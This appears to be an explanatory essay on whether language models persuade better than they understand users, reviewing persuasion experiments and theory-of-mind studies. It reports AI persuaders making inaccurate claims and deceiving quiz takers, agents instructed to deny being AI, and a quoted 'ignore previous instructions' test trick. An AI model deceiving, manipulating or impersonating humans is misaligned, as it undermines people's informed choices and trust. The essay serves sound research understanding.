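# Are language models better at persuading people than at understanding them?

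## What persuading and understanding mean, and how they can be compared

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People ask these chatbots about politics, money, health and their families, and the answers sometimes change what they think or do. Changing a person's mind seems to require some idea of what that person thinks or cares about. For example, a car dealer who notices that a customer worries about fuel costs will talk about fuel costs. It would be odd, but possible, for a program to persuade people well and understand them badly. Experiments could show whether this is true of language models, but few have tested both skills together.

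Studies of both skills have produced mixed results on whether models outperform people. In persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems shifted political opinions more than champion debaters did. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled earlier studies comparing models with human persuaders, found almost no average difference. In understanding, *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. In *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), models read a simulated user's account of someone else's behaviour and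 had to name that person's hidden motive. The best model also got 81% right, but a panel of human raters got 88%.

### The terms, in one conversation

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that she can't stand her job any more and asks whether to quit. She leaves out that her manager shouted at her in a meeting that afternoon, and that her savings would last two months. The chatbot asks whether something happened today, and she mentions the meeting. It replies that it knows how she feels, that the manager behaved unfairly, and that she would be better off finding another job before she quits. She decides to wait.

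Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, so the chatbot has persuaded her. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of persuasion. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, such as the point that a job search can outlast a person's savings. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken the person's own decision-making. Inventing a figure for how many people regret resigning would be manipulation, and so would playing on her fear of never finding work again. Deception, which means instilling false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation, but a chatbot can play on a fear without saying anything false.

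Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits persuasion to giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. The broader sense, which includes manipulation, suits experiments better because researchers cannot tell from a shift on an opinion scale whether good reasons or tricks produced it. El-Sayed and colleagues also admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the medical evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Their definition of manipulative output does not require intention, as many philosophers do, so researchers can apply it without first deciding whether a program can intend anything.

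Persuading someone with good reasons can still cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who is rationally persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing about the child's allergy. Similarly, a chatbot could give the woman excellent general reasons to resign while knowing nothing about her savings.

Self-presentation is how a model makes itself appear to the user, for example as human, caring, attentive or confident. A chatbot does this when it tells a user that it knows how she feels. That sentence may help persuade her, and it is easy to produce. A reply can get the user's point right or miss it, whether it sounds attentive or flat.

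Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone using it to interpret the woman's message might guess that she wants agreement that the manager was out of line more than she wants to leave. In psychology's classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she isn't looking, and the child must say where Sally will search. Moore, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) that a rule such as "people look where they last saw a thing" gives the right answer without any reasoning about beliefs. They also object that the person or model taking such a test only observes. In a conversation, a speaker has to use their understanding of the other person's beliefs and desires to choose what to ask and say in order to change those beliefs and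 desires. Moore and colleagues call this ability planning theory of mind.

Understanding a user means correctly inferring their beliefs, feelings, intentions or needs and acting on that inference. This definition covers only the model's behaviour, not whether it has inner experience.

### Eliciting, inferring and acting

Understanding in this sense takes three steps. A chatbot can elicit information by asking what happened today, infer from the answer that the woman is hurt and not yet set on leaving, and act on that by discussing the meeting before it brings up notice periods. It can fail at any one of these steps and still succeed at the others.

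People predict each other's opinions much more accurately by asking than by inferring. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, recruited 104 couples and had one partner predict the other's answers to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Partners who used whatever strategy they liked got an average of 4.9 answers exactly right. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in the other's life, imagining it through the other's eyes, got 3.95. Those who spent the five minutes asking about the statements got 8.6. When partners asked about only half of the statements, their accuracy rose only on that half. Across all the groups, partners believed they had about 14 right, when the average was about six. A test that gives a model a finished story measures only inference and leaves out asking questions, which helped these couples most.

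A model can also predict what another agent will do but fail to use that prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict another agent's behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to it functional theory of mind. They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its own play was barely better than random. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, it scored 0.97 points per round less than perfect play, while random play scores one point less on average.

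Later models, which do much better than Llama 2 on most tasks, have shown the same gap on harder ones. In *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of coordination between agents, Gemini-Pro correctly answered 63% of the questions about beliefs on the hard tasks but completed only about 7% of the tasks. Agents can also fail these tasks for reasons unrelated to beliefs, so not all of that gap comes from failing to use what they understand. *SI-Bench* (2025) found a milder gap in ordinary conversation. Leading models outscored a human expert on written reasoning about a social situation, perhaps partly because they wrote more, but the best of them scored 5.94 for its reply, while the expert scored 6.40.

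Persuasion can work without any of the three steps. Moore and colleagues note that a persuader may succeed with memorised arguments, with rhetoric, or by telling people facts they had not heard. This makes a gap between persuading and understanding possible.

### How a language model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. It can then continue any passage plausibly but is not yet good at conversation. Post-training shapes how it answers. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, training rewards the answers that people prefer and penalises the ones they do not. Because people cannot judge every answer, developers usually train a separate reward model on a sample of human judgements and use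 it to score answers. A high score means that people liked an answer, or probably would have, but does not show that the answer reflected a correct understanding of the user.

### Two scores without a common unit

Researchers usually score persuasion as a shift in opinion. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the result with that of a control group who had chatted about something neutral, so that ordinary changes in people's answers would not count as persuasion. Simon illustrates a ten-point shift on such a scale with someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

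Understanding is mostly measured by accuracy, the share of cases in which the model gets the right answer.

A model's lead over people in persuasion is hard to compare with its lead in understanding, because no fact fixes how many points of opinion change equal one correct guess about a motive. For example, a model might move opinions by 10 points where human persuaders move them by 5, and name a listener's motive correctly 60% of the time where people manage 55%. The model leads by 5 points on both tests, but the ratio of its score to the human score is 2 for persuasion and about 1.09 for motives. The ratio for motives also changes if scores are measured from chance. If the motive test offers two options, guessing alone gives 50%, so the model is 10 points above chance and people are 5, a ratio of 2. With four options, chance is 25% and the ratio is about 1.17.

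Three yardsticks get around this in part.

A human baseline, meaning how well people do on the same task, shows whether a model is better or worse than people at each skill. With enough people, it also shows what share of them the model outperforms. If a model outperformed 99 of 100 people at persuading but only 60 of 100 at understanding, it would be fair to call it better at persuading, relative to people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes a similar approach, using data from human populations to set the scale for each ability. Hackenburg and colleagues can make this comparison for persuasion because they estimated the effects of 275 individual persuaders, none of whom had a higher estimated effect than their AI. Studies of understanding often include far fewer people.

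One way to judge a model's score is to measure how far it has moved from chance toward the best achievable score. On a two-option test, 60% is a fifth of the way from guessing to perfection. But the best achievable score may be below 100%. When Taubenfeld and colleagues showed raters the raw events, the majority named the right motive in 97% of cases. When raters saw only the user's first message, the figure was 88%, probably because some messages leave out necessary information. A model that scores 81% is therefore closer to the best achievable score than it seems. This measure works poorly for persuasion, which has a natural zero but no known maximum. On a 100-point scale, a listener who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points, while one who starts at 30 can rise by 70.

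A task that requires both skills addresses the question most directly. Moore and colleagues had persuaders try to convince listeners whose knowledge and values they were either shown or had to discover. This design can show whether success at persuading depends on understanding the listener, though only for that task. *PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) takes a looser approach, using 200 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give a mark called a delta to comments that change it. Models had to predict the poster's belief, emotion and intent after reading a comment. They also had to pick which of two comments had earned the delta, which is easier than writing a persuasive comment.

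### Which people to compare with

Whether a model scores above or below people can depend on which people it is compared with. Zamani and colleagues gave their four-option forecasting questions to three computer science students, whose scores differed widely.

| Correct forecasts (%) | Belief | Emotion | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student | 85 | 65 | 85 |
| Average of the three | 70 | 60 | 72.5 |
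| Weakest student | 50 | 52.5 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83 | 59 | 80.5 |

The model scores lower than the best student on belief, emotion and intent, but higher than the average student on belief and intent. Each student answered 40 questions of each kind, so one question is worth 2.5 points. The model trails the best student on belief by less than that.

A panel's majority vote is a higher standard than the performance of a typical member. The 88% reported by Taubenfeld and colleagues is the score for the majority vote of ten raters, and they say they did not mean it as a measure of average human ability. If ten people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time, counting a tie as half. Real raters tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so the individual raters were probably right more than 70% of the time. The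 best model's 81% could still be higher than the typical rater's score, but we can't tell from the panel's score alone.

An older study of a simpler program shows the effect most clearly. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) compared a program's predictions from people's Facebook Likes with the judgements of people who knew them. Stanford News (2015) reported that the program needed 10 Likes to judge personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, enough for the program to be more accurate than a family member but not a spouse.

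How the people took the test matters too. The 56% that Schlegel and colleagues cite comes from the studies that originally validated the tests, so the people did not take them alongside the models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and models the same instructions, response format and tools, and testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, warns that the human baseline can be artificially low if testers do not draw out people's full ability. It asks developers to report how much time people had, what resources they could use and how the testers motivated them.

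Recent persuasion research has compared AI with strong human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their debaters to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The human groups moved opinions by between 4.7 points, for ordinary online workers, and 9.7, for debaters the researchers had coached on the AI's methods, while the AI moved them by about 13.9. The AI beat every human group, so the choice of baseline changed only the size of its lead. But when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Comparing that result with the emotional intelligence scores would mean measuring a model against champions in persuasion but against average test-takers in emotional intelligence.

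## How language models change people's minds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion in the usual way, with ratings before and after a conversation and a control group. It covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants also explained their view in a text box at the start. They were then randomly assigned either to a model instructed to argue for a particular stance or to the control group, which had no persuasive conversation. The conversations could run for two to ten exchanges and lasted nine minutes on average.

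The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. Suppose both groups start at 50, the people who talked to the model finish at 62, and the control group finishes at 52. The effect is 10 points rather than 12, because the control group's ratings rose by 2 anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so any difference between them at the end comes from the conversation or from chance. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, first described the effect as each person's change from before to after, and added a correction when Ben Tappin, one of the researchers, explained the calculation. Allowing for people's first ratings still makes the estimate more precise, because people who start at 80, for example, tend to finish high whoever they talk to.

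Experiments with human persuaders must also account for differences in talent. If one debater holds 18 conversations, that person's talent affects all of them, so they are not 18 independent tests of what debaters can do. In their 2026 comparison of AI with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore included a separate term for each persuader and each listener.

### AI against expert persuaders

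That comparison consists of four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a persuader, typically for six exchanges and 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell listeners whether the persuader was a person or an AI. They used six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and instructed the models to persuade by providing information.

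Ordinary online workers were the baseline. To find more persuasive ones, the researchers ran a knockout tournament in which 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations, and invited 87 of the best to face the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

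| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while the table's other rows combine all three experiments. In the first experiment, the AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points, so coaching narrowed the gap by about two points, more than the table suggests. Among listeners who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

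Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the listener's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance.

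Making the AI slower and briefer did more to close the gap with human debaters. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers held a version of the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and the difference between it and the coached debaters was zero, give or take 1.7 points. Because the researchers changed both speed and length in this version, the experiment can't separate their effects.

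Some of the human persuaders tried to work from the listener's point of view. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned one would provide. The participants were also strangers typing to each other. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a friend or a doctor, whom the listener already knows and trusts, might do better against the AI.

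### Donations, and what remained after months

The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion could get listeners to give up money, not just move a slider on a survey. Listeners had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand they talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to explain concretely what a donation achieves, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors gave about 13 pence more.

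In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the listeners again. Among the people who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When Save the Children donors and non-donors received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. The AI's large initial lead over human persuaders therefore becomes small within a year unless people keep talking to it.

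### Why earlier studies found no lead

In OpenAI's own tests, reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model's articles and text conversations were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons. Spoken conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour over people, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models tested ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More than half of the comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation. The results varied more than chance would explain, so the near-zero average includes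 some comparisons where models were more persuasive and others where they were less persuasive. When several features of the studies were analysed together, models did relatively better in conversations than in single messages, but the authors warn that this analysis may be fitting noise because it had only 12 results.

Larger experiments support the point that conversation makes models more persuasive. In the *Levers* study, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. The parity in the meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence of how well a 2026 model persuades people in conversation.

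One of the seven studies had already found a model more persuasive than paid humans. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, who pushed them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Both sides earned money for success. People followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Most of the gap came from deception. Claude got people to choose the wrong answer in 45.7% of attempts, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. Quiz takers without a persuader got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answers and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones.

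Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, while the humans' success stayed level. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall lead over the human persuaders from the first study. Even with models from 2024, then, whether a model persuaded better than people did depended on which model researchers tested and how long participants interacted with it.

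### What makes a model more persuasive

The *Levers* study examined which changes to a model make it more persuasive. One was scale, the amount of computation used in the first stage of training. Across the models, ten times more computation was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion. Later training (post-training) could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues treat as equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, and the later version was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger.

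Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also trained models to persuade, using two methods. First, they fine-tuned a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations, which brought no clear gain. Second, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would move the listener, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 points by which the open models moved listeners without it. It took Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. For models that companies had already post-trained heavily, the gain averaged only 0.6 points.

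The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Each conversation used one of eight prompts, most of them based on theories of persuasion. Telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, the best result. The two prompts that did worse than the basic instruction, moral reframing and deep canvassing, both ask the model to attend to the listener. Moral reframing ties the argument to values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's views at length before arguing.

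The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the conditions in the study, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion, and for 75% among the models that companies had post-trained.

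The 2026 experiments fit this pattern. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Once the analysis adjusted for the number of claims, the AI no longer had a clear advantage over the human persuaders. Slowing the AI also lowered listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their sense that it understood them by only 7.

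Liu and colleagues suggested a different cause: confident wording. Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders, and these words were associated with greater success. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the AI used fewer such words than people did. Confidence may help in a two-option quiz, where the listener wants to know how sure the persuader is, but it doesn't explain the AI's lead in persuading people about policy.

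Counting claims shows only that they correlate with persuasion. Lin and colleagues ran a more direct test, taking facts away, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), a study in which chatbots argued for candidates in national elections. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that among more than 2,300 Americans, two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. When the researchers stopped the Canadian chatbot from using facts, its effect fell by more than half, according to Polskie Radio. Scientific American adds that many participants were still persuaded a month later.

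Facts may matter less when the goal is to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 people for *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Their models raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. Providing information again drove the changes in opinion, but they found no evidence that it drove the actions. The later donation experiment doesn't settle whether facts matter less for actions, because the researchers gave Claude only one set of instructions and compared it with people, not with a Claude that used another method.

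### More persuasion, less accuracy

The researchers had a model with web search rate the accuracy of each claim in the *Levers* conversations from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The model rated 81% of all the claims as more accurate than not.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive lowered the share of their claims that were accurate. When the later GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the earlier, less persuasive GPT-4o. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Imitating successful conversations, which had not made models more persuasive, raised accuracy by about 5 points. The conditions with the greatest predicted effect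 moved opinions by 15.9 points. In those conditions, models made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conditions.

The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to produce 25 claims instead of 10 presumably runs short of good ones.

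Stafford sees the whole pattern as good news because it means that people respond to evidence rather than to psychological tricks, and he expects them to stop trusting models that feed them falsehoods. The quiz experiment gives some support to that expectation. When quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. But those quiz takers knew the answer, while listeners in the policy experiments mostly couldn't tell when claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

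### Personal data

If persuasion depends on knowing the listener, a model should be much more persuasive when it starts with information about them. The *Levers* study tested this in three ways. The simplest method included the listener's first rating and their written explanation of it in the model's prompt. The second fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with this material and nine further facts, including the person's age, education, party, and how important the issue was to them. The third gave all of this information to the reward model that chose between replies.

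Together the three methods added 0.43 points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues explain why the gain could be so small. Personalisation helps only if different people respond to different arguments. If one argument for a policy moves everyone by 10 points and another moves everyone by 8, a persuader should always use the first and gains nothing from knowing the listener. If instead each argument moves a different half of the listeners by 12 points and the rest by 4, a persuader who guesses averages 8 points, while one who knows which argument works better on each listener gets 12. A gain of 0.43 suggests that people are closer to the first case.

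At least two other explanations are possible. People may differ a good deal, but models may fail to use what they know about someone to make a better argument, just as they sometimes fail to act on what they infer in other tasks. Or the personal data may have told the model little that it wouldn't have learned from the conversation. A model without that data still reads the listener's replies, and someone who opposes a policy usually gives a reason within a message or two. The comparison measures how much it helps to have information about the listener in advance, but not how much a model gains from understanding what the listener tells it.

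A smaller experiment found a large benefit from much less information about each person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people debate either each other or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In some debates, one side knew the other's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. The rise in probability is smaller. If 30 in 100 people would otherwise have agreed more, about 44 in 100 would do so after debating GPT-4 with the facts. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3%, which could have been chance. Human debaters who had the facts did no better than those who lacked them, and perhaps slightly worse, although they had only minutes to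 use them.

Several differences could reconcile the two results.

- Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages. A persuader with room for 25 claims can include something for everyone, but one with room for three or four has to choose.
- They deliberately left out topics that need data or research, which removes the kind of argument that worked best in the *Levers* study.
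- GPT-4 wrote its opening before it had seen much from its opponent, so facts in advance had more to add.
- There were about 150 debates in each condition, and the plausible range for the 81.7% runs from 26% to 161%. The comparison that isolates personal data, GPT-4 with it against GPT-4 without it, only just passed the usual test for ruling out chance. Small studies that pass narrowly tend to overstate the effect.

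The last point probably explains some of the difference. The first three suggest that knowing the listener helps most when the persuader can't say much, which could be tested.

Other studies are similarly divided on whether personalising messages helps. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) both review research in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles beat generic ones, alongside large studies that found little gain over a good generic message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested written donation appeals and found that personalised ones raised more than generic ones in one of two experiments. In both, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A persuader who is unsure about a listener therefore has a reason to use a generic message. The result may also help to explain why average gains are small, since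 the losses from bad guesses would offset some of the gains from good ones.

### Listeners who don't argue back

Language models may persuade people partly because people know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought it had no real opinion or a fixed one. They apparently saw little point in arguing with it.

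*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people contradicted the persuader in 29.2% of conversations with a model and 38.9% of those with a human. The conversations with humans came from only one of the four experiments, so the two groups of listeners may have differed in other ways.

This can't be the main source of the lead over experts, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell listeners whom they were talking to, though some will have guessed. They mention the related possibility that long, rapid messages leave less opportunity to argue back. People who open a chatbot outside experiments know what it is, so the reluctance that Tomaino describes would be an additional factor.

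Objections are also a persuader's best source of information about the listener. A person who objects that a policy would raise their rent tells the persuader which point to answer. If people object less to an AI, it gets less of this information, yet it still persuaded them more in Tomaino's experiments.

### Can facts replace an understanding of the listener?

These results suggest that a persuader with enough facts may not need to understand the other person. The University of British Columbia's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a small experiment that also supports this idea. The 33 participants pretended to be considering a change such as going vegan, and they found GPT-4 more persuasive than human persuaders, although the humans were better at asking questions to find out about the participant. GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two the humans wrote,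 and it offered practical help, such as the names of vegan brands.

A persuader who makes many claims may not need to understand the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a long list may simply look like a strong case, or more claims may make it likelier that the listener hears the argument they are most open to. In the third case, the persuader doesn't have to know which argument that is. Suppose one argument in ten would move a given listener. A persuader who understood the listener could use just one that works. A persuader choosing at random would have a 41% chance of including at least one that works with five arguments, a 72% chance with 12, and a 98% chance with 37.

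However, the number of claims doesn't show how the model chose them, because a claim that answers what the listener has just said counts the same as one that ignores it. Results for the persuasion reward model in the *Levers* study suggest that the choice matters. The reward model added about 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.3 points per claim, that should have added about a third of a point, but the actual gain was 2.3 points, so most of the benefit came from something other than extra claims. The reward model scored each reply in the context of the conversation so far, so it may have favoured replies that suited the listener. Or it may have favoured replies that would work on anybody, which seems more likely given the small gains from personal data.

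The number of claims alone also doesn't easily explain the coached debaters' results. They made 54% more claims, an increase of about 1.6, which puts them at four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims more carefully or worded them better, but the evidence for this is weak, because a broader analysis found no clear difference between people and AI at the same number of claims.

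Listening may still help a model persuade people, even though deep canvassing failed. A model that spends three of its seven turns on questions has four left for arguments, and it may have asked poor questions or used the answers badly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues limit their conclusion to these strategies as current AI carries them out.

A cleaner test would hold the number and quality of claims constant and vary only whether the model could see the listener's replies. If the model were equally persuasive either way, it would not have been using the replies. None of these experiments did this. The closest one compared a conversation with a 200-word message, but the conversation also gave the model far more room to present facts.

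## How language models present themselves

People can't see how a chatbot arrives at a reply, so they form an impression of it from the text alone. That impression can change how much they argue, as it did for Tomaino's participants, and how much they are willing to disclose. Different features of the text can make a model seem human, seem to understand and care, or seem sure of what it says. A model can create most of these impressions while knowing very little about the user.

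### Seeming human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether people can tell them from a person in a typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 students and 158 online workers. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was the person. Judges who couldn't tell them apart would pick the program about half the time.

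| Program | Instructions | Games in which the judge picked it as the human (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With a persona | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | With a persona | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36 |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23 |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21 |

The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak opponent. Some judges who thought ELIZA was human said an AI wouldn't be so rude.

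The persona was an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture. The instructions were to use some slang, leave out full stops and apostrophes, answer mostly in fewer than five words, and not pretend to know much about the world. GPT-4.5 passed as human twice as often with this persona as without it. The instructions with and without the persona both supplied recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as the pay for taking part. But the model had no information about the individual judge, except that he or she was a fellow student or online worker.

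Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned the style of the language or the flow of the conversation. Judges were right most often when they said something strange to see how the other side would react, or tried a known trick such as telling the program to ignore its previous instructions.

Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style can't fully explain the result. A model may fail because it sounds like a machine, but to win it has to seem more human than the real person the judge is also talking to. This is a fair argument that GPT-4.5 has conversational skill, since it had to follow what the judge said and reply sensibly. But the median game lasted eight messages, and a player can make small talk for that long without working out what the other person believes or wants.

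In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 786 people who, unlike judges in a Turing test, had not been told that any of their partners was a machine. Groups of three chatted for ten minutes about a survival exercise, a moral dilemma or the plot of a film. In some groups, one or two of the three were AI agents instructed to write casually, make small mistakes and deny being an AI. Afterwards, participants labelled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". They labelled 32% of the AI teammates and 28% of the human teammates as AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

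The conversations contained plenty of evidence about who was human, but participants looked for it in the wrong features. Their explanations mentioned fast replies, fluency, repetition and a scripted feel. They tended to label faster teammates as AI, but in groups of two people and one AI, speed didn't separate the AI from the people. The AI did use fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and a more conversational style, which participants tended to take as a sign of a human. A statistical model that used such features picked out the AI in 95% of these groups, compared with 33% for guessing.

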